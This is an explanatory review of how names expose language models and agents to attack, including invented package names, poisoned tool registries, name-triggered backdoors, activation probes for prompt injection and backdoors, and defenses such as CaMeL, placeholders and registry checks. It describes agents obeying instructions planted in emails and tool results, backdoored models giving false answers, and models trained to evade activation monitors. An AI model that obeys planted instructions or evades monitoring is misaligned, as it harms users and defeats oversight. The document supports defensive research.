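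In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered the package name "react-codeshift", which appears to blend the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name had spread through instructions written for AI agents without anyone planting it, and agents were trying to run the package.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the prompts used by Spracklen and colleagues, and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of all five. Just over half of the 104 names differed from a real package's name by one character.

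Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight of them invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. One with 1.5 billion parameters invented almost half of its packages.

Churilov also measured how often people register the invented names. Of 2,282 names, 25 became real packages within about six months. At least one of these contained malware, and at least one other only reserved the name. The list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but only one was registered, about the same rate as for names that stayed private. The comparison could have detected only a large effect of publication, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

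At least 23 other names that models suggested had belonged to malware before the study began. The registries had removed the malware, but the models still recommended the names.

The invented name comes from the model's weights and the harm happens in outside software, so the attacker doesn't need to change the model or anything it reads. In Karttunen's terms, the model's answer sets up a discourse referent for something that doesn't exist, like the unicorn that Bill saw. A reader could treat the invented name as a mistake, but a package manager only checks whether a package is registered under that exact name, and an attacker can register one.

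### Names that agent software keeps

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a calculator, a file system or another agent. The software around the model keeps a registry, a list that links each tool's name to the code that runs it. A registry can carry over from one session to the next, unlike the model's activations. If somebody changes the code behind "calculate", later sessions will run the new code whenever the model calls "calculate".

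Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, studies states of this kind and describes each one with three functions:

```
N: name → code                                   (name binding)
T: event → set of names it activates             (event triggering)
P: (name, context) → further names and contexts  (propagation)
```

In Wang's example, one agent registers a tool called "normalize_data" that writes dates as year, month and day. Another agent later calls the tool by name, expecting the American order, and gets the wrong format. An ordinary log shows only a successful call.

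Wang tested which function matters most by switching each one on and off while planting false facts, preferences, instructions or personas. With name binding alone, the planted content appeared in 95% of answers from Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and 45% from Llama-3.1-8B. Without name binding, the figure was always 0%, whichever other functions were on. Event triggering and propagation added little.

This result is weaker evidence that names are special than it seems, because, as Wang points out, it is partly built into the experiment. The planted content entered through name binding, so switching off the binding also removed the content. We would learn more about names by comparing a meaningful tool name with a random identifier, which the experiment doesn't do.

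How long the planted content lasted depended on its type. In Llama-3.1-8B, planted preferences and instructions still affected every answer after ten turns, but a planted sign-off style fell from 90% of answers to 10%. From the start, Llama and GPT-4o-mini rejected the claim that Lyon is the capital of France, but two Qwen coding models kept repeating it. Wang argues that a model can check a claim about France against what it learned in training, but has nothing to check a preference against. That fits the stored-knowledge view, at least for the models that rejected the claim.

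The problem can also grow as agents pass work to each other. In a chain of four agents, the share of affected output rose from 40% to 75%.

All the scenarios in these experiments are artificial. The paper also describes how a malicious add-on for AutoGPT, an early agent program, could replace a command and survive a restart. Wang's conference slides call this a publicly disclosed attack that has since been patched, but the paper says the scenario was constructed from AutoGPT's documented features and never tested on a working copy. None of this is evidence that anyone has used the method in practice.

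A registry acts through outside software, and its effect reaches the model as text, for example when a tool returns a result. The software stores information about the tool between sessions, so the model doesn't have to.

### Which cases need a name

The table separates the cases by where the effect runs and whether something other than a name could take its place.

| Manipulation | Where the effect runs | Does it need a name? |
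|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger | Weights | No, descriptions and arbitrary strings also work |
| Planted attitude | Weights | No, the target can be a topic such as abortion |
| Invented disease or contest | Mostly the present text | No, any subject that few pages cover could work |
| Invented package | Weights, then a package registry | Yes, the exact name |
| Replaced tool in an agent | Agent software, then the present text | Yes, the exact identifier |

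The two cases that do need a name need it because software looks things up by string, which is unrelated to discourse referents. A package manager, for example, can't install a package from a description such as "the tool that updates React code". A random identifier would work just as well for the software. A meaningful name only makes a model more likely to suggest the package or choose the tool.

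Names are useful triggers for poisoning mainly because people already use them in prompts. Millions of people might ask about a politician or a phone without knowing that the name is a trigger, but this ordinary use could also expose the behavior. An arbitrary string has no effect until somebody puts it into a prompt. A name also lets the attacker harm or promote one particular person or company, which a random string can't do.

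These attacks exploit three facts: names are common in users' questions, little has been written about new names, and software treats a name as an address. The attacks do not require models to keep a better record of named things than of other things.

Poisoning attached to a name may work differently from poisoning attached to another phrase. To test this, researchers could poison a model to react to "James Bond", then give it texts about "Agent 007" and texts about the ornithologist James Bond, from whom Ian Fleming took the name. If the model reacted to the texts about Agent 007 but not to those about the ornithologist, it would have attached the reaction to an entity. If it reacted only to the texts about the ornithologist, "James Bond" would be an ordinary trigger phrase.

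## Reading entities inside the model as a defense

A manipulated model may still represent a text faithfully and go wrong only when it answers. If a text says that Greg is a nurse and the model answers that he is a physicist, the activations at "Greg" and "nurse" could still have matching tags. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) hypothesize that this happens often. If they are right, a monitor could read the facts from the activations and ignore the answer, much as probes could still read the current value when Qwen answered with an old one.

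### From activations to facts

Feng and colleagues tested this mainly on Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on instructions. Each of their texts describes two people and gives each a country, a job and a favorite food, which makes six facts. Their method, called propositional probes, recovers these facts in three steps:

1. Four probes look for names, countries, jobs and foods. At each token, a probe compares the vector in layer 20 of 40 with one direction for every item on its list. It outputs the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
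2. A similarity measure scores how strongly the model has bound each country, job or food to each name.
3. The method pairs each country, job or food with the name that has the highest score. If "nurse" matches "Greg" better than "Laura", it outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

The method doesn't need to read the verb, because every item on the list of jobs goes with WorksAs and every country with LivesIn. The probes are also simple to build. The direction for "Peru", for example, is the average activation for "Peru" minus the average activation over all the countries. Measuring how strongly two words are bound is harder.

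### Finding the binding subspace

The earlier work on binding IDs could estimate the difference between two tags, but not which directions of the vector hold tags in general. Feng and colleagues call these directions the binding subspace. They could have fitted it to examples of bound words, but a fit would capture only the tags in those examples. Instead they erased a binding and looked for changes that restored it:

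1. They take a text such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore." They move the two people's tags to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the two countries. The model can then only guess who lives where.
2. They add a small change x to John's vector and a small change y to Spain's. They subtract x from Mary's vector and y from Singapore's.
3. They ask where each person lives and average the probabilities of the two correct answers. This average, F(x, y), is 0.5 when the model is guessing. It rises if x and y match each other as the two halves of a tag do.

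Changing only the names shouldn't help, because the countries would still have nothing to distinguish them. The researchers therefore need pairs of directions that have an effect together, which a mixed second derivative measures:

```
H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y          (at x = 0, y = 0)
```

H is a block of the Hessian, the table of all of a function's second derivatives. Each entry gives the effect of changing one direction at the name and one at the country at the same time. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then ranks combinations of directions by the strength of their effect. The top 50, out of 5,120 dimensions, make up the binding subspace. The similarity between tokens s and t is:

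```
d(s, t) = z(s)ᵀ U S² Uᵀ z(t)
```

Here z is a token's vector in layer 15, U contains the 50 directions, and S contains their strengths.

To test the subspace, the researchers swapped only this part of the vectors at two names. The model then gave each person the other's country, as expected if the subspace holds the tags and not the names themselves. The swap also worked with a third person, although the researchers had computed H from texts about two people. When they used a subspace from a competing method, which trains directly on such swaps, the swap failed for the second and third people.

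The subspace also seems to connect later expressions to earlier ones. In one text, Greg lives in Peru and Laura in Italy, and the next sentence says that "the former" likes cheese and "the latter" likes spinach. The tag at "the former" matched Greg's, even when the sentence mentioned "the latter" first. A phrase that refers back to a discourse referent should share its tag, but the evidence is plots of only two texts.

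### What the probes recover

The researchers trained the probes on texts made from a template. They tested the probes on more template texts, on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. However, they also used some stories and translations to choose the cut-off below which a probe outputs nothing. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact and allowed only answers from the lists.

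The table gives two scores. The overlap score divides the number of correct facts in the output by the number of distinct facts in the output and the text combined. An output that assigns one of the six facts to the wrong person scores 5/7, or 0.71. An output that finds all the words but pairs them at random scores about 0.33. The stricter score is the share of texts for which the output was exactly right.

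| Text | Overlap, probes | Overlap, model's answers | Exactly right, probes | Exactly right, model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% | 100% |
| Stories | 0.90 | 0.98 | 55% | 93% |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 26% | 40% |
| Templates, prompt injection | 0.99 | 0.49 | 98% | 7% |
| Stories, prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.48 | 55% | 4% |
| Spanish, prompt injection | 0.76 | 0.51 | 24% | 6% |
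| Spanish, backdoor | 0.68 | 0.00 | 9% | 0% |

The prompt injection was a sentence at the start of the text telling the model to always answer the opposite. It ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. For the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. The model then got every fact wrong, while the probes still recovered most of them. But the share of probe outputs that were exactly right fell from 26% to 9%, so the fine-tuning changed more than the last step before the answer.

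These attacks suit the hypothesis because they tell or train the model to answer wrongly without changing the facts in the text. If an attacker instead added a false sentence about Greg's job, a faithful representation would include the false job, and so would the probes' output.

The third test, on gender bias, used texts that state the genders of two people with different jobs. Some went against the stereotype, for example with a female CEO. The researchers compared the model's answer about each person's gender with the word, "male" or "female", that the binding measure linked to the person's job. In the abstract, Feng and colleagues describe the decoded facts as faithful in all three settings. That is too strong for this one, because the probes were also less accurate on texts that went against the stereotype, though the gap was much smaller than for the model's answers. The researchers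 attribute this to bias affecting both how the model binds words and how it answers. When bias affects the binding, the representation itself is unfaithful, and reading it can't correct the error.

### A closed list of facts

The probes can find only what is on their lists, which contain 60 first names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 jobs. The job list doesn't include "nurse" or "physicist", so these probes couldn't have produced the paper's example, WorksAs(Greg, nurse). A monitor for news or company documents would need lists of names and relations that nobody can write in advance, and an invented name such as "bixonimania" would be missing from them.

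The method also has no step for negation. If a text said that Greg isn't a cook, the probes would probably detect "cook" and match it to Greg, and the output would be that he is a cook. Facts that change are another problem, because Tang and colleagues found little sign that models update each box as they read. After several changes, there may be no current record for a monitor to find.

Word order caused errors even in simple texts. Some texts introduced two friends by name and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". On these, the probes got both countries right only 44% of the time. Random pairing would score 25%, and pairing by order would score zero. Requiring the two people to have different countries raised the figure to 76%. With three people, the measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third, and Feng and colleagues say it may be too noisy for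 more than two.

### A warning instead of a list of facts

A monitor that gives a single warning when the model has read something malicious could be useful even if it doesn't recover every fact. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already use classifiers on activations to detect harmful requests. The study applies the idea to AI agents that read instructions planted in emails, web pages and other tool results.

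The researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated tasks such as banking and booking travel. Just before the agent starts each reply, a linear probe predicts whether the latest tool result contains a planted instruction, regardless of whether the agent then obeys it. They trained probes for eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. They tested the probes on tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from the training data.

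The probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on AUROC, which is the chance that a random text with an attack gets a higher score than a random text without one. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe on Kimi-K3 scored 0.977, so the signal doesn't disappear in very large models. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test results to pick the best layer for each model. But a probe trained on AgentDojo scored 0.965 on two other benchmarks, and one trained only on English text scored 0.940 on Chinese text.

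The probe may detect something simpler than an attack. Dong and colleagues asked the models about 128 possible descriptions of a situation and compared the answers with the probe's scores. "Prompt-injection risk is present" wasn't the best match for any model. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contains a directive about how to respond. Many harmless emails contain directives too, so a probe that relies on directives could raise false alarms in an ordinary inbox.

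### Acting on the warning

Many of these models followed the planted instructions even though their activations contained the warning sign. In some cases their written reasoning never mentioned the risk, and in others they mentioned it but obeyed anyway. Dong and colleagues therefore used the probe to trigger a warning. When the probe's score passes 0.5, software inserts a short warning against planted instructions at the start of the model's reasoning, and keeps doing so for the next three turns.

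The table shows results for three of the six models tested, under the most difficult attacks. "Always" means the software inserted the warning on every turn, without using a probe.

| Model | Attacks that succeed: no defense | Always | With probe | Ordinary tasks completed: no defense | Always | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
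| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |

The warning itself stops the attacks, since inserting it every time works about as well as letting the probe decide when to insert it. The probe helps by leaving ordinary tasks mostly undisturbed, but this advantage can be small. For Qwen3.5-27B, adding a plain safety reminder to every tool result, which requires no access to activations, cut the attack success rate to 0.1%, and the model still completed 89.0% of ordinary tasks. With the same reminder, 18.2% of attacks on Qwen3-8B still succeeded, so the probe is more useful for the weaker model.

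The probes also stayed accurate when another model kept rewriting the planted text until the attack succeeded, with AUROC scores of at least 0.99 for both models tested. Neither this attack nor a sentence telling the agent not to encode any awareness of the injection was optimized against the probe directly, so an attack that was could do better. McGuinness and colleagues (2025) trained models that could evade activation monitors they had never encountered, which gives some reason to expect this.

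### How many attacks a probe catches

A monitor that checks every message must raise very few false alarms, so it needs a strict threshold. A probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate at that threshold. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) reports both measures for probes that detect malicious chat messages. It uses 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious messages, and tests each probe on a benchmark left out of its training.

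Adding a short instruction after the user's message raised the probes' AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and benchmark. The instruction tells the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and the probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. The software then discards the instruction, so the reply the user receives doesn't change. The table shows averages over the nine benchmarks.

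| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms, no instruction | Attacks caught, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |

Detection failed almost completely in some cases, which the averages don't show. On one set of prompt injections, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 0.5% of attacks at the strict threshold.

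Telling the model to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, improved AUROC about as much as naming the real categories, but naming the categories helped at the strict threshold for Llama and Gemma. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects whether a message is really harmful. They tested only chat messages, so the catch rates may differ for agents that read tool results.

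Even the best of these averages would be hard to rely on when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 messages are malicious. A monitor with the Llama probe's rates would catch about five of them and raise about 100 false alarms. These rates could be acceptable if an alarm only inserts a warning into the model's reasoning, but not if it blocks the message or calls in a person.

### A trigger that language probes miss

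Backdoors are harder to monitor because the defender may not know what to look for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words at the end of an English text make the model continue in French.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's nine tokens into the vector at the last position. The signal stays there until the final layer, where the feed-forward step turns it into French words. Probes trained at every layer to tell French from English recognized ordinary French text throughout the model, but they classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. The signal was still present in those layers, since replacing the vector at the last position at any layer almost completely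 removed the switch to French.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in directions that are orthogonal to (independent of) the direction for ordinary French. The evidence is limited, because French and English didn't differ in a consistent direction in the layers where the signal was hardest to see. The study also covers only one trigger in one model, but it shows that a reasonable probe can miss a signal that controls the output.

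This is consistent with the hypothesis of faithful representation. The text before the trigger was in English, so the probes described it correctly, but they didn't detect what the model was about to do. A probe trained on triggered texts might find the signal, but a defender would need to know the trigger to make those texts.

### What different backdoors share

A defender might not need to know the trigger if different backdoors used the same internal features. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, and recorded which features differed most between the two. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors.

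These features also affected backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to find them. Suppressing one feature reduced success by 96% for a backdoor that reverses sentiment labels and by 79% for one that gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. Strengthening another feature produced the wrong sentiment label on 89% of prompts without a trigger. Blocking the shared features during fine-tuning often kept a backdoor from forming. For example, it cut the success rate of a backdoor that makes the model obey harmful requests from 95% to 3%. This defense works only for someone who controls the fine-tuning.

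Detection was less successful. A classifier trained on one backdoor and tested on others had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. On a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, its AUROC was 0.523, which is close to chance.

The shared features also failed on a backdoor that resembles the poisoning of a name. Its training data pairs dates in 2027 with Israeli dishes and earlier dates with dishes from other countries. The model learns a broader association, so when a prompt has a 2027 date, it names Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. The shared features were barely active on such prompts, and changing them didn't reliably stop the bias. Only two features controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

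Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that most of their backdoors switch the model into a different mode of behavior, while this one changes what the model associates with a subject. If so, a detector for mode switches might also miss a planted attitude towards a politician or company. They tested only one backdoor of this type, but it is the one most similar to attacks that target an entity.

### What a monitor can promise

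Monitoring facts would be most useful for comparing what the model has read with what it answers. If the probes find that Greg is a cook but the model calls him a lawyer, something has gone wrong, even if the cause is unknown. In a narrow setting with known names and a few fixed relations, this check could catch an instruction to lie or a backdoor that falsifies answers.

The check doesn't measure whether the text is true. A model that faithfully represented and repeated the hoax pages about the invented eye disease would show no mismatch. The check wouldn't help with an invented software package either, because the package comes from the model's weights and doesn't appear in any text the model reads. A planted attitude might also go undetected, since a model can represent every fact about a politician correctly and still describe the politician unfavorably.

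Users of closed models can't see the activations, but Dong and colleagues offer a partial solution. They ran texts from other models' tasks through Qwen3-8B, and a probe on its activations detected planted instructions about as well as each model's own probe did. A small open model could therefore screen a closed model's input. It couldn't reveal a backdoor in the closed model, because the backdoor is in the closed model's weights.

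## Handling names outside the model as a defense

Software around a model can defend it without reading its activations, so this also works for closed models. The software can replace names with placeholders, check them against a registry, store their referents in ordinary variables, or block them.

### Replacing names with placeholders

If a name makes a model answer from memory, hiding the name should make it rely on the text. Bare placeholders did stop GPT-3.5's memorized answers, but the model then did badly on the task. Wang and colleagues therefore gave each placeholder a loose definition. For the sentence about Bill Gates going to a Microsoft building, their method works like this:

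1. Replace "Bill Gates" with "subject_entity" and "Microsoft" with "object_entity".
2. Ask the model for two names similar to each original.
3. Tell the model that subject_entity can be Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs, and that object_entity can be Google, Microsoft or Meta.
4. Ask the original question with the placeholders in it.

GPT-3.5 then called subject_entity a visitor instead of a founder. The lists show that the sentence is about a businessman and a technology company, but not which ones. Memorized answers became much more common when the two real names had the same position in both lists, apparently because the model could still pair Gates with Microsoft.

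In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) tested placeholders on financial news. They had GPT-3.5 judge whether each headline was good or bad for a company's stock, using either the company's real name or "Blahblahblah" in its place. They then calculated the return, ignoring trading costs, from buying the stock after good news and betting against it after bad news.

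The model's stored knowledge could affect the result in two ways. It might include what the stock did next, which would make the model's predictions look better than they are (look-ahead bias). General knowledge of the company might also interfere with the model's reading of the headline, which the researchers call a distraction effect.

| Headlines | Period | Average daily return, real names | Average daily return, placeholders | p-value |
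|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | During training period | 0.251% | 0.310% | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | During training period | 0.107% | 0.138% | 0.017 |
| Collected from the web | After training period | 0.163% | 0.111% | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | After training period | 0.061% | 0.122% | 0.064 |

Placeholders raised the returns during the training period, although they should have lowered them, since memory of later prices can only help. Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction hurt the returns more than memory helped them. The results after the training period are too uncertain to show whether placeholders help with new headlines.

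A later study, *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), found that placeholders made predictions worse. GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' conference calls and estimated the risk of a credit downgrade. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized the outcomes. Its estimates were better with the original transcripts than with anonymized ones, and the same was true of two other models and of news headlines.

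They explain the loss with an example. A struggling retailer that lays off 10,000 people may be close to failure, while a profitable technology company that does the same may be controlling its costs carefully. After anonymization, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees". The software removed numbers as well as names, so names account for only part of the loss. Keeping the numbers recovered more of the original estimates than keeping place names did, and so did keeping the names of companies and executives.

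### Guessing the name from context

A placeholder also fails if the rest of the text identifies the entity. Most models would recognize the company in "Blahblahblah announces release of new iPhone". Glasserman and Lin therefore looked up to 20 products and services for each company in a Google database and replaced those too. Other clues can remain, however, and Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025) that models can often work out masked names and dates from the surrounding text. This fits the experiment in which harmless biographical details led a model to take on Hitler's persona.

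Removing more context makes guessing harder but also removes more information. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes replacing names with other names instead of placeholders, which keeps the text natural. However, a famous replacement could bring its own associations. Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't fully work, according to research by Sarkar and Vafa (2024) that the paper cites.

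These studies aimed to make models more accurate and didn't test placeholders against an attacker. Replacing "James Bond" with a placeholder before the model reads it should keep a backdoor triggered by those words from activating, even if the defender doesn't know about the backdoor. It wouldn't stop a backdoor triggered by "this talentless actor", because software that looks for names would leave that phrase unchanged. Placeholders also don't work when the user asks about the named person, since the model can't describe a politician without knowing which one.

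### Checking names against a registry

When a model recommends a software package, a program can check that the package exists in the registry before anyone installs it. This check keeps anyone from installing an invented package only until an attacker registers the name.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore adds a second check for Python packages. If PyPI has a package with the right name, a classifier evaluates ten features of the name and its registry entry. Two of these, the number of maintainers and whether the entry links to a GitHub page, provide 82% of the classifier's signal. A simple handwritten rule using two features worked equally well. An attacker could presumably add a GitHub link and extra maintainers, which would make the check easier to fool.

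The system flagged 179 package names in code from two Llama models, counting repeats. About half weren't on PyPI, and the others were there but looked suspicious. Raj and Sahu conclude that checking only for existence would have missed half of the invented names. That estimate is probably too high, because many of the suspicious names are correct in the code where they appear. For example, programmers install the image package Pillow but load it with "import PIL". The name "pil" accounts for 36 of the 90 suspicious cases, and "faiss", "tabula" and "skimage" are similar. These names are dangerous only if somebody tries to install them. Churilov made a similar mistake in earlier versions of the study of frontier models and, after correcting it, removed 26 names from the list of shared inventions.

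When the system flagged a package, it had the model try again and then sent the task to a larger model. The final code passed the system's check for 76% of 300 prompts, about a third of which were designed to provoke mistakes. For the rest, the user would get a warning not to install the packages. On ordinary data engineering tasks, the smaller model's code always passed.

Registries can also block risky names. Churilov sent PyPI a list of more than 100 names that all five models had invented, and PyPI replied that its rules left only 41 of them open to registration. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some variant spellings as the same name.

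Developers can also use a registry to train models not to invent packages. If an attacker registered an invented name first, the training would treat that name as correct, a problem researchers call oracle poisoning. This would seldom happen at present, because people have registered few of the invented names.

How much a registry check proves depends on who can add names. Anyone can add a package to PyPI, but getting "bixonimania" into an official classification of diseases would be much harder. A check against such a classification could have warned users about the hoax, but it would also raise false alarms about newly discovered diseases.

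### Keeping referents in ordinary software

A model can act on something without reading it if other software stores it under a variable name. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using this to protect assistants from prompt injection. The design has three parts:

- a privileged model, which reads the user's request and can use tools
- a quarantined model, which reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools
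- a controller, which is ordinary software that runs the tools and stores the results

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. Neither the email nor the summary enters the privileged model's context, so instructions hidden in the email can't make that model use a tool.

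The variables work like the records in Karttunen's text-reading machine. The controller opens a record for the email, and the privileged model can refer to it later by its label. Because this record is separate from the model's activations, faulty binding can't mix it up with another record, though the model could still use the wrong label.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, found a gap in this design and built a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, which looks roughly like this:

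```
message = fetch_latest_email()
addr    = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
send(to=addr, subject="Reminder", text="We meet tomorrow")
```

Suppose an attacker wrote the email, and it gives the attacker's address as Bob's and tells the assistant to delete the user's files. The instruction to delete files fails in either design, because the program has no step that deletes files and the quarantined model can't add one. But in the original dual-model design, the false address would go into "addr" and the attacker would receive the reminder, or a confidential document if the user had asked the assistant to send Bob one.

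CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches a tag to every value to record where it came from:

| Value | Source | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| message | The user's inbox | No |
| addr | message, through the quarantined model | No |
| subject and text | The program written from the user's request | Yes |

Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy allows emails only to trusted recipients, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve the address. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case in a formal language for tracking information. In that case, the planted text can't change the subject or body of the message, and the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted.

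CaMeL doesn't verify that the address is Bob's. It would also stop the reminder if an honest colleague had sent Bob's new address, so someone has to write policies for such cases or the user has to approve each one. Willison worries that people who get too many approval requests will approve everything.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that in the original tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Later tests confirm the security but find a much larger drop in performance. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested CaMeL with four models, and no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Without CaMeL, 21.2% of attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded. But with CaMeL, the share of ordinary tasks Qwen3-max completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%, and it took about 13 times as long on the tasks they timed.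 In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

Both papers present competing systems, so the researchers had less reason to get the best performance out of CaMeL. However, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, also reports a substantial loss. Giving each agent in a team its own CaMeL reduced success on professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, was 13.4 points.

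Much of the drawback comes from having to plan before reading. The privileged model has to write code to handle an email or search result without having seen its content or format. It also can't follow legitimate instructions that arrive later, such as when a website emails a code and explains where to enter it. Planning is even harder when an agent controls a computer through its screen. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a plan for such a task contains about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo.

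CaMeL also does worse outside AgentDojo. In the ToolFence tests with Qwen3-max, 12.3% of attacks through tool descriptions succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 38.1% without a defense. For attacks spread over many steps, the rates were 35.2% and 76.3%. CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, which may explain why instructions planted in them still work.

ToolFence leaves the agent's usual workflow unchanged and checks each tool call against what the user authorized. If the user asks to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, it rejects any recipient that comes from another source. It stopped every AgentDojo attack, while Qwen3-max still completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks. But if the attacker forged the bill itself, the payment would presumably go through.

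### Passing names between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. Each agent has its own instance of CaMeL. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

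The first two agents handle the planted text only as a variable, so it doesn't affect their plans. But the coordinating agent inserts the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, and its privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' information to the attacker.

The researchers fixed this by dividing messages between agents into two parts. One contains instructions and can't include anything derived from a tool's output. The other contains variables, which keep their tags and which the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% with separate CaMeLs and 0.0% with the two-part messages. The change lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage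 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in this benchmark without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this doesn't make it immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

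### Blocking names

The crudest defense is to stop a model from producing a name. In late 2024, ChatGPT ended its replies with an error when it was about to write certain people's names. Willison (2024) lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names caused no error for developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, so the block was probably in the software around the model.

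Several of these people had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. Hood, an Australian mayor, had settled with OpenAI out of court over false claims. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI soon fixed the problem for "David Mayer", but that other names still caused the error.

Blocking a name affects everyone who has that name. A report in the AI Incident Database (2024) gives the example of a teacher who can't use ChatGPT to sort a class list because one student is called David Mayer. It also describes how an attacker could add a blocked name to a web page, which might stop ChatGPT from processing the page. This attack doesn't require any instructions to the model, so a probe trained to detect planted instructions might not detect it.

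Blocking a name doesn't remove the model's stored knowledge about the person. A filter that looks for "Brian Hood" wouldn't stop the model from repeating a false claim about "the mayor" if the conversation had already made clear which mayor. But it would block a correction that used Hood's name.

### Which attacks each measure stops

The table applies the four measures to the attacks described earlier. Most entries are inferred from how the measures work, since researchers have tested only a few combinations.

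| Attack | Placeholders | Registry check | CaMeL | Name block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggered by a name | Yes, if the software replaces the name first | No | No | Only on input, if the defender knows the name |
| Planted attitude towards a name | Only if the model can't guess the name | No | No | Only by blocking all answers that use the name |
| Hoax on web pages | No | Only with a list that outsiders can't easily change | No, the summary can still be false | Only after someone discovers the hoax |
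| Invented package | No | Yes, until somebody registers it | No | Yes, if the registry prohibits the name |
| Replaced tool in an agent | No | Only if it also checks the code | No | No |
| Instructions hidden in an email | No | No | Mostly | No |

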